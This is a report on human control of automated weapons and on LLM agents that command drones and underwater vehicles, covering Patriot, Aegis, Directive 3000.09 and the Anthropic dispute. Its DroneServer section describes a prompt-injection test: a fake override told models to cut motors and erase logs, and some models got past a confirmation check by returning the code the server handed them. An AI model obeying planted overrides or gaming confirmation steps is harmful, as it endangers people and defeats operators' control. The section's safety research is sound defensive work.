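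| Auto SM | Carries out more of the steps | Still has to act before a missile is launched |
| Auto-Special | Fires at anything that matches the statement | Can stop the engagement |

Despite its name, Aegis's Auto SM mode needs approval before it acts. Auto-Special is the only mode that goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it, as PACT's level 4 did. Public accounts of the modes don't fully agree. For example, P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists a "casualty" mode in which Aegis does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

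The captain can apply different rules to different threats at the same time. In an invented example, one statement lets Aegis fire automatically at anything below 300 feet, faster than 500 knots, within 15 nautical miles, closing on the ship and not responding to IFF. An object at 500 knots would cover those 15 miles in 108 seconds. A second statement makes Aegis wait for approval before engaging an aircraft at 20,000 feet, because the crew has more time to identify it.

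In Scharre's account, crews write and test statements in advance, and they need the captain's permission to activate one that can fire automatically. A key-operated switch also blocks every launch until a crew member turns it. The captain can therefore load an automatic-fire statement in port and leave it inactive for the whole voyage. The Navy's engineers decide what a statement can refer to, but the ship's officers choose the numbers and can change them at sea without asking the manufacturer.

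Human approval does not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the captain of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes authorised a missile launch that shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's own data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

### The Tornado that matched the description of a missile

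Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, also classifies objects by rules that people set beforehand. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in May 2004. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired. According to the findings, the crew made the decision to fire, which fits Patriot's semi-automatic mode.

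The software applied its rule correctly but misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because the designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the Patriot crew had followed the self-defence rules in force.

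Other failures kept the crew from catching the mistake. The board thought a fault had probably stopped the Tornado from answering IFF challenges. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed link to headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, with too little on false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

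### A rule that is too broad

The real criteria are secret, but invented ones can illustrate the problem. Suppose three objects are heading for a battery and none answers IFF. Under a broad rule, an object counts as a missile if it is faster than 200 metres per second and descending at 5 degrees or more. Under a narrow rule, the thresholds are 500 metres per second and 20 degrees.

| Object | Speed and descent | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
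|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet with a broken transponder | 220 m/s, 6° | Missile | Not a missile |
| Fast anti-radiation missile | 800 m/s, 30° | Missile | Missile |
| Slow anti-radiation missile | 280 m/s, 15° | Missile | **Not a missile** |

Under the broad rule, the battery's software and crew can do everything correctly and still kill two friendly pilots. Under the narrow rule, the battery would not fire on their jet, but it would also miss the slow missile. If intelligence officers are confident that the enemy has no slow missiles, the narrow rule is clearly better, but if they are wrong, the battery's crew may be killed.

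The right breadth also depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the area. In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only about one for every 20,500 sorties but two of the eleven targets in this count. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had shot down friendly aircraft at the same rate per sortie, they would have made up about 0.2 per cent of the targets. Commanders might then have accepted the rule, despite the risk to friendly aircraft, to protect their troops.

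The second loss came on 2 April 2003, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the battery was in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby setting kept it from firing. The system fired after an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them and apparently not realising that this would allow it to shoot.

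The Defense Science Board blamed weak identification of friendly aircraft, poor links between batteries and other sensors, and an operating approach that relied heavily on automation, which operators were trained to trust. That approach was better suited to a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to query each target, than to airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more oversight by operators. That alone would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because an operator did approve that launch, based on a misleading symbol.

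### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's general policy, usually called Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

US Defense Department policy requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may do this by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon, and may leave the individual shots to its software. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and the revision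 kept that approach.

Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

Autonomous weapons normally need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the project, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive the weapon, the same officials must approve it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but the Defense Department must tell Congress about any waiver.

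However, the policy exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Aegis and Patriot largely fit that description, so the senior review would not normally examine the kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado. The exemption is reasonable because these weapons protect people who have no time to defend themselves by hand, but the short engagement time also makes a bad rule hard to catch.

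Critics disagree about what is wrong with the policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart of the approvals. The article said this might intimidate officials working on robotic weapons, but that the policy still did not forbid any such weapons.

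The phrase "specific target group" gives commanders considerable discretion. The policy's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm that a brigade launches at such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft have found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones may search the area for individual tanks, they are selecting targets that nobody has seen since the launch, under a permission given for a group that no longer exists. The Pentagon could remove much of this doubt by limiting the permission to a set area and giving it an expiry time.

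### Changing a weapon after approval

A change to an approved weapon can bring more testing, a new senior review, or neither.

| Change | What it triggers |
|---|---|
| A software correction after operational testing | Tests to confirm that the safety features still work |
| A new way of operating, including one that the system has learned | Further testing and evaluation |
| Substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets | A new senior review, if the weapon needed one and the difference is large enough to undermine the earlier approval |
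| A new number in a rule, within the range already approved | Normally no new senior review; the commander decides |

The last row covers most of what a ship's captain does with doctrine statements. It lets the captain respond to a new threat the same day, but it also lets one officer make a rule much broader without any outside check.

The surroundings can also change while the weapon stays the same. Patriot's criteria might have been reasonable in a war against an enemy with many kinds of anti-radiation missile, but they became too broad in Kuwait even though nobody had changed the code. The Pentagon is now trying to reduce repeat reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memorandum reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services will rely on an earlier safety review if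 a weapon is set up and used in the same way, "unless a material change creates a new risk". This could work well, provided reviewers look beyond the equipment and count busier friendly airspace as a material change.

Someone also has to notice when a rule no longer suits the conditions in which a system operates. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may be settled later. The office that helps manage training on the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

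### Whether the Directive changed in 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, to issue the update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year. As of late November, the January 2023 text appeared to be the latest public version. The secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a change, but the public may learn of it later.

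*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision, approved in April, of the Pentagon's separate guidance on choosing targets. The revision describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true, since the guidance is about future systems and the official was describing present ones.

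### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

A weapon's permissions may have to change in flight, when nobody can convene a review. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes that a weapon lose a permission as soon as the evidence supporting it degrades, and regain it only after deliberate checks. "Permission" here means what the software may do without new human input. Legal authority stays with commanders and operators.

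The proposal addresses what happens when a weapon's readings hover around a threshold. For example, an armed drone may be allowed to attack only while it knows its position. If permission returns with the first good position reading, the drone can repeatedly lose and regain permission as the signal comes and goes. An enemy jamming the signal can then influence when the drone may fire. Engineers solve a similar problem in thermostats by having the heating switch on and off at different temperatures.

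In Oktenli's process, designers and legal reviewers first list the evidence that each action needs. They then write separate rules for losing a permission and for regaining it. The software ties every restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so the permission lapses if, for example, the target track changes. Finally, testers use short bursts of interference to check whether the recovery rule lets the weapon regain a permission too early.

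In an invented example, a commander has approved a drone's attacks on rocket launchers inside a marked area. The drone finds its position in two ways, by satellite and by comparing camera images of the ground with a stored map. It loses permission to attack if the satellite position disappears or differs from the camera-based position by more than 50 metres. To regain permission, the two positions must agree for 30 unbroken seconds, and then an operator must confirm the target. The table compares this rule with a simpler one that restores permission as soon as any satellite position returns.

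| Time | What happens | May attack, simple rule | May attack, deliberate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The two positions agree within 10 m | Yes | Yes |
| 10 s | Jamming cuts off the satellite signal | No | No |
| 40 s | A satellite position returns, 400 m from the camera's | **Yes** | No, because the positions disagree |
| 42 s | The satellite signal disappears | No | No |
| 70 s | It returns, within 20 m of the camera's position | Yes | No; the 30-second count starts |
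| 85 s | It drops out for one second | No | No; the count returns to zero |
| 86 s | It returns, within 20 m | Yes | No; the count starts again |
| 116 s | The positions have agreed for 30 seconds | Yes | No; the drone asks the operator to confirm |
| 125 s | The operator confirms the target | Yes | Yes |

At 40 seconds, the false position could make a lorry in a nearby village appear to be inside the approved area, and the simple rule would let the drone attack it. A longer count alone would not be enough protection, because an enemy who can fake a satellite signal for two seconds may be able to fake it for a minute. The drone detects the false position by comparing it with the camera.

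During the outage the drone can still fly, watch the target, relay data and return. Oktenli says designers should decide on these remaining permissions before the mission and withdraw only those whose supporting evidence has failed. The safety systems on the Banshee and the rocket act to contain a vehicle in trouble, whereas this drone only loses permission to take the most harmful action.

### The weapon that fails when its crew needs it

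One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and so create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

That is persuasive for an attack that can wait, but the proposal has a weakness that Oktenli doesn't fully answer. A slow recovery makes occasional jamming much more effective. If brief interruptions come every *P* seconds and recovery takes *R* seconds, the drone may attack for a share of the time equal to

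(*P* − *R*) / *P*, or zero if *P* is no greater than *R*.

If *R* is 30 seconds and an interruption occurs every 40 seconds, the drone has permission for a quarter of the time, and less once the wait for the operator's confirmation is counted. If an interruption occurs every 30 seconds, it never has permission. An enemy could therefore stop every attack by jamming for one second in every thirty, which uses less energy than continuous jamming and makes the jammer harder to find.

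A delay is more serious for a ship defending itself. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and comes into view 24 kilometres away arrives in 80 seconds. A recovery as long as the drone's last one, which took 39 seconds, would use almost half of that time. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive weapon needs a different recovery rule from a weapon operating near civilians. The ship can see a missile on its own radar without satellite navigation, so losing the satellite signal need not affect its defences. But if the radar is failing, the ship might have to shoot on poor evidence or not shoot at all, and the captain must decide beforehand which risk to accept.

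The proposal might have helped the Tornado, but only if designers had applied it to the first decision to fire as well as to recovery, because Patriot's evidence had not degraded and then recovered. The system counted the lack of an IFF reply towards classifying the aircraft as a missile, although an aircraft with a broken transponder also gives no reply. If the rule had treated the lack of a reply as missing evidence and required the classification to persist, the battery might have held its fire long enough for the software to correct itself. Oktenli reports no trial of the proposal, so it is unknown how many real missiles would get through during such a wait.

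### Whether a supplier may limit military use

All of these limits come from the armed forces or from companies working to their requirements. In 2026 Anthropic, the supplier of the AI model Claude, tried to keep limits of its own, which led to a dispute over two uses it wanted to forbid.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's court petition, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract that July. In September the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

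Negotiations failed, and on 4 March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and has so far won one case and lost the other.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised national security functions. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions,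 but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her, along with Judge Lin's finding that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

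The judges were partly disagreeing about two different powers. The first is the power to set a restriction that the buyer knows about at delivery, like a drone's read-only speed limit. A commander can plan around such a limit or buy something else. The second is the power to alter the model later without telling anyone, which could remove a function in the middle of an operation. This is much harder to defend, even if the supplier has good motives. A contract can allow the first power and prohibit the second, but a court or, as some researchers propose, a chip would still have to enforce it.

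NSPM-11 favours the government on both. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The approval requirement is a sensible protection against unannounced changes, but the ban on blocking use could also cover a refusal that the company built in openly and the department accepted when it signed the contract. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. According to the introduction to a Council on Foreign Relations assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, many people see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

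Suppliers have a case for setting limits because they may know better than the buyer where their product is unreliable. A carmaker can define an operational design domain, and a company that has tested its model for office work can reasonably refuse to vouch for its use in a weapon. The government replies that elected officials and commanders, not private companies, answer for the use of force. A supplier's veto could also leave troops without a tool they had trained with. These arguments are partly compatible, because a supplier can decline to sell for a particular use without keeping control over what it has already sold.

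The Pentagon and Anthropic may have held similar positions on current weapons. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which is roughly what Anthropic wanted to guarantee. They disagreed about who could change that limit later. The term "lethal autonomous warfare" also had no settled meaning. It could cover only weapons that meet the Directive's definition of autonomous, or it could extend to an AI that plans an attack for a person to approve.

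Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove its restrictions or the Pentagon to accept them. For now, a supplier can ask for limits and the department can refuse to buy. The appeal will determine whether the department can also bar contractors from using the supplier's products in their defence work. Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against ordinary contractors. The government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The designation that the panel upheld stays in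 place until the full court decides.

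## AI agents that command vehicles within fixed limits

A warship's captain can read every engagement rule before activating it, but nobody can list in advance every instruction a language model might send to a vehicle. A language model is a program that takes instructions in ordinary text and writes text in reply. Engineers can turn it into an AI agent by giving it a set of commands to choose from and software that carries out its choices and reports the results. The quarry drone's flight manager could then type "survey the north pit and come home", and the model would choose the commands for the take-off, the passes and the landing.

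The same request can produce different commands because the model generates its words partly at random. Its output also depends on the text it receives during the mission, which might include a web page with a hidden instruction to fly somewhere else. Tests can show how a model usually behaves, but they can't rule out a bad command.

A dependable limit on a language model that commands a vehicle has to sit in separate software that the model cannot write to and that checks each command before the vehicle acts. An instruction from the flight manager to stay inside the fence is not enough, because the model receives it as text and may not follow it. Rockets already keep their rules separate from the program that evaluates them. A vehicle under a language model also needs one program to propose actions and another to check them.

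### What a model can ask a drone to do

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, describe a program called DroneServer that does this checking. They published the first version of the paper on 21 January 2026 and expanded it with tests that ran into September. DroneServer sits between the model and the drone's autopilot, which can be ArduPilot or PX4. A command reaches the drone in five steps:

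1. The operator types a request into an application.
2. The application sends the request to the model, with a description of the server's 98 tools, which are the functions the model can call.
3. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to use, such as "fly to" and a set of coordinates.
4. The application passes this call to the server, which checks it.
5. If the call passes, the server sends the autopilot a MAVLink command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step.

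The application and the server communicate through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, so the same server works with models from different companies. The model usually runs in a data centre, while the autopilot keeps the drone stable without the model's help.

The 98 tools cover 223 of the 238 functions in a standard MAVLink programming library, but the researchers had tested only 61 of the tools with working autopilot software. One tool only waits and monitors the flight. Without it, a model tends to send the command to fly to the first waypoint immediately after the take-off command, and the drone can fly into the ground before it has climbed.

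The server sorts calls by how much damage they could do.

| Kind of call | Examples | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Ask for the progress of a mission | None |
| Normal | Take off, fly to a point | The call must pass the limits on height, speed and place |
| Critical | Cut the motors, clear the autopilot's geofence in the air, change a safety-related parameter | The caller must also send back a single-use confirmation code |
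| Emergency | Land or return at once | No code and no limit on how often |

The server has its own geofence in addition to the autopilot's, which may be missing or switched off. If the drone's position data goes stale, the server refuses to start a flight or send the drone anywhere new, but still accepts commands to land, hover or return. The checks together take a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call, so leaving them out would save almost no time.

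The model can change some limits itself. In one test mission, the researchers ask it to raise the autopilot's waypoint speed and then restore the original value. A manufacturer could prevent the model from changing such settings with a parameter lock. Only the limits in the server are read-only to the model, and the people who run the server can change them.

### Why the model only monitors a managed mission

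For a longer flight, the model can write a list of waypoints and submit it to the server as a "managed mission". The server checks the whole plan against its own geofence and uploads it to the autopilot, which flies it. The server returns a mission number to the model in less than a second. The model can then request progress reports, and the server also has tools to pause, resume or abort the mission. The model does not revise the waypoints in flight, and the plan cannot change in response to weather reports or air traffic data.

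Ramos Silva and Burke restrict the model to monitoring because language models are bad at watching something continuously. A model answers a prompt and then stops. It has no clock, and it tends to check on a flight too rarely. Keeping one tool call open for the whole flight would prevent the model from doing anything else until the drone landed. Because the plan is stored in the autopilot, the drone can continue its flight if the conversation ends or the application crashes.

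Four safety responses work without the model:

- at 25 per cent battery or less, the drone returns to its launch point;
- at 10 per cent or less, it lands;
- if it crosses the geofence, it returns;
- if it loses its link, the autopilot follows its own stored response.

The server triggers the first three responses. If it restarts during a flight, the autopilot keeps flying the plan, but these responses are unavailable until the server recovers. An operator who wants them available throughout the flight also needs to set equivalent responses in the autopilot.

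### Flights in simulation and in a netted cage

The researchers wrote ten test missions, from a short hover to a survey of sixteen waypoints. They judged success from the drone's flight data, because a model's report of success may be false.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Six flying missions in simulation, 11 model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Eight of the 11 completed 90 to 100 per cent |
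| 110 simulated trials of an order to fly 50 km north, far beyond the fence | No drone left the permitted area |
| A 37.8-minute simulated mission that a fixed script ran, with no model | Completed despite a four-minute disconnection |
| The same long mission with a model supervising | Six of nine scored trials failed |
| A mission the models had not seen before, flown on two real quadcopters by models from five companies | All ten flights succeeded |

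Across the study, 914 of 1,037 scored trials passed. The researchers relaxed some scoring and test conditions after flights had begun, which could only help the models. But they calculate that changing the main distance threshold moved the failure rate by 0.3 percentage points.

The long mission shows that a model can be a worse supervisor than a simple script. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute part of the trouble with multi-step missions to their own tools. A tool could report on one leg of a flight in words that could also describe the whole mission, and the model, which tracked its progress only through the conversation, acted on the report. Their remedy is to let only the component that stores the mission's progress report it.

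The real flights are weaker evidence than the simulated ones. The two quadcopters flew in a 20-foot netted cage, with a safety pilot holding a radio override. The server blocked commands to fly beyond a fence just inside the netting, but ten successes in a cage can't show how often a model would fail over a quarry.

### The code that the model could simply send back

In one test, researchers sent the models a fake system override with a fake authorisation code, telling them to cut a simulated drone's motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server rejected every fake code and the climb. But some models kept trying, and a few of those cut the motors.

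They did this by following the server's own procedure. When a model requests a critical action, the server replies with a warning and a valid confirmation code, and carries out the action if the model sends the code back. This stops a model that calls the wrong tool by accident, but not one that has accepted a bad instruction, because the server gives the code to the same program it is meant to restrain. Ramos Silva and Burke call the procedure "a round-trip, not a wall". The same failure occurred with a model of 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and with one of 235 billion, so using a larger model does not fix the problem.

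Sending the code to the flight manager's phone would be better, and the researchers leave a separate second step of this kind for future work. However, it would again depend on a person who may be busy or out of contact. The limits on height, speed and location work without anyone's response, and they held in every trial.

The server also gave the intended response in all 29 cases of a separate safety test. The researchers wrote those cases themselves, and six only check that earlier defects have not come back. They acknowledge that an outside attacker might think of something they missed. They had already missed one gap, which once let the emergency-stop tool cut the motors without the code that the ordinary command required.

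### Language models under water

This arrangement is harder to use with an underwater vehicle, since its operator may be unable to approve anything during a dive. Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues tried a cautious version in *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where a Llama-based model turned requests such as "inspect the port side of the hull" into structured tasks. They tested the language part only in simulation. Their lake trial tested a different program, which kept one real vehicle and one simulated vehicle in formation.

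*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives models a larger role, also in simulation. One model identifies the type of mission in the operator's request, another determines whether the vehicle can do it, and others plan it, carry it out and diagnose faults. All of them use an ontology, a structured database of missions, equipment and the abilities each mission needs. The operator can ask for changes to the plan and approve or edit the commands during the mission.

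The test mission was to map a structure in 3D and test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. One simulated vehicle could do both tasks, one could only do the mapping because it had no manipulator arm, and one could do neither. The table shows how often each model correctly judged what each vehicle could do, with and without the list of required abilities. Each figure comes from five runs.

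| Vehicle | Llama3, with / without list | Qwen2.5, with / without list | GPT-OSS, with / without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do both tasks | 60% / 100% | 20% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Can do one task | 80% / 40% | 20% / 0% | 100% / 40% |
| Can do neither | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Ellis and colleagues conclude that the ontology is worth having. It clearly helped for the vehicle without an arm, because without it models sometimes wrongly classified the whole mission as possible. But two of the three models did worse with the ontology when the vehicle was fully equipped. This step hardly needs a language model. Once the database holds the abilities a mission requires and the abilities a vehicle has, an ordinary program can check that the vehicle has every required ability, and it will get the same answer every time.

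The models planned the simple mission well and the harder one badly. GPT-OSS produced inspection plans that would succeed in all its runs, but its plans for the anode test would succeed in only 40 per cent of runs, and the other two models never produced a workable plan for that test. Qwen2.5 was the best at identifying mission types, getting 100 per cent right against 87 per cent for the others. In the simulator, GPT-OSS then carried out the inspection with 100 per cent accuracy. These models ran on a laptop and were probably much weaker than the commercial ones in the drone tests, so the figures are better evidence of the need for checks than of what the best models can plan.

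In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) argue against letting language models control vehicles for now. They work at NATO's maritime research centre in Italy, and their experience of sea trials suggests that the bottleneck is often finding out what has gone wrong. For instance, a sensor program restarts, the acoustic link weakens and the vehicle intermittently loses its measurement of speed over the seabed. A model could read the logs, put these events in order and rank the likely causes for the operator. On board, it could select the most useful data to send over a slow link. It might also help the operator compare a few possible new routes, but the decision would remain with the operator and the existing planning software.

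The paper contains no experiment, so the time saved is still a guess. Diagnosing faults is a fairly suitable role for a model that makes mistakes, because an operator can check a diagnosis before acting on it. However, a tired crew could still accept a convincing but wrong diagnosis and relaunch a faulty vehicle.

### Limits from the user, the surroundings and the machine

DroneServer puts most of its checks in one place. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that one checkpoint can never be enough, because the facts it needs become available at different times. Their proposed three-layer architecture is untested. They illustrate it with a care robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that residents are well, bring water if needed and leave resting people alone.

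| Layer | When it checks | Where its limits come from | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot looks at its surroundings | The user's role, the request, policies and ethical rules | Rejects a plan that forgets the water or enters a room during rest hours |
| Operational | After the robot has estimated the state of its surroundings, before it moves | The operational design domain | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor |
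| Functional | Continuously while it moves | The robot's physics, such as safe speed and force | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the arm's force during a handover |

The operational layer also sets the authorisation level, which tools the robot may use, and how long it may run before the next check. Each layer passes its limits down to the next. If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports the problem upwards and the robot makes a new plan, which must also pass the checks.

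Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single program running all three checks would still contain three stages, only hidden. Their claim therefore concerns the number of checks more than the number of programs. Keeping the checks separate is still useful, because an inspector can test each one and find out which failed.

They also want to calculate the safety of the whole from its parts. If the user, operational and functional layers do their jobs with probabilities *p*_U, *p*_O and *p*_F, the chance that all three do so is at least

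*p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2.

If each layer has a 0.99 probability of working correctly (an invented figure), the robot is safe at least 97 per cent of the time, even in the worst case, where no two layers fail at the same time. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure these probabilities for a language model, whose steps depend on one another and whose plans vary from run to run. Replacing the model would also mean measuring them again.

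### A rescue drone with legal clauses in a chip

The other proposal concerns the authority behind a limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI system to a responsible person or organisation and attach legal documents that software can enforce. These documents would state each rule both as a sentence for people and as a condition for the machine. Simulations to measure whether AULA reduces harm were still running when the paper was written.

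Their example is Operation ACME VIGIL, a fictional exercise in which an autonomous drone searches for people in alpine terrain for the armed forces of "State A". It would work as follows:

1. A planner writes the mission plan in the usual military format and adds clauses that software can check.
2. An officer approves the plan. The approval gives the plan legal effect, and the system records that officer as the person who set its scope.
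3. Before launch, a control system on the ground sends four clauses, PC-E1 to PC-E4, to an enforcement chip in the drone. It keeps two others, PC-C1 and PC-C2, for itself.
4. During the flight, the chip tests each manoeuvre against its four clauses and refuses any that falls outside them.
5. The mountains cut the radio link, as the planner expected. The chip goes on checking, and the drone's authority lapses when it reaches the limits in the plan.
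6. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of what the chip allowed and refused, and the ground system checks this record against its two clauses.
7. If the officer has withdrawn permission in the meantime, the order arrives with the next message, and the chip stops the drone from acting under the plan.

The on-board AI can't change the clauses, and neither can the officer while the link is down, so an expiry time is valuable. Suppose the plan lasts 60 minutes and the officer cancels it after 20, while the link is down, because a helicopter is entering the valley. If the link returns at 45 minutes, the drone will have flown for 25 minutes without valid permission. If the link never returns, the expiry time limits this to 40 minutes. A shorter plan would reduce the danger to the helicopter, but might end the search before the drone had covered the valley.

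The clauses should allow the drone to land or fly home after the authority lapses, because a chip that cut the motors could drop the drone on the people it was looking for.

### What a separate checker lets through

All these designs rely on a checker to contain a model that nobody fully understands. The checker can guard only against dangers that somebody has written into a rule and that the vehicle can detect. In these invented cases, the rescue drone could obey every rule and still fail to help the person it was looking for.

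| What the drone does | Why the chip allows it | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Flies every pass above low cloud and reports the valley clear | Its route and height are within limits | A rule that an area counts as searched only if the images are sharp enough |
| Searches the easy slopes first and runs out of time before the gully where a walker last saw the climber | Every leg is inside the search area | An officer who approves the order of the search |
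| Descends towards the climber and loosens snow above | It keeps the permitted distance, and no sensor can detect unstable snow | A person's approval for any close approach |

The first two cases, like the survey drone's trip to the wrong pit, break no safety rule. They are worse in one respect, because the mission was authorised and appears successful in the report, so rescuers who believe the report might go home.

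A well-written rule can also fail if a reading uses a different scale from the one the rule expects. Ramos Silva and Burke found that the library's documentation described the battery reading as a fraction between 0 and 1, while one version of the autopilot returned 77 for a battery at 77 per cent. A rule that sends the drone home at 0.25 would not trigger at 20 per cent, because the reading would be 20. The researchers corrected this. They also report five cases in which confusion between height above sea level and height above the launch point turned "20 m above home" into an order to fly underground.

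The designers accept that a checker has limits, but they differ on what to add. Ramos Silva and Burke concede that their server can refuse commands it recognises as unsafe but cannot guarantee the model's intent. Bensalem and colleagues say the user layer should catch a plan that does not fulfil the request, as when the care robot's plan leaves out the water. This requires turning an informal request into conditions a program can test, which they list as an unsolved problem. They also admit that their guarantees cover safety but not usefulness, so a layer that blocked every action would count as perfectly safe.

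Blycha and colleagues propose several checks on an AI agent. One program could compare the agent's actions with a standard in ordinary language, such as "do not mislead customers", and refer doubtful cases to the responsible person. Another could watch for departures from the agent's normal behaviour. A third could learn from the responsible person's past decisions and narrow what the agent may do, but never widen it. Auditors or a court could examine the records afterwards.

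Several of these safeguards work least well when the rescue drone most needs them. The drone can't ask an officer while the link is down, so it must wait, skip the action or return home. People who receive too many requests also begin to approve them by reflex. AULA would respond to too many requests by narrowing the system's scope or requiring a second approver, which may leave the drone with less freedom just as the search becomes difficult.

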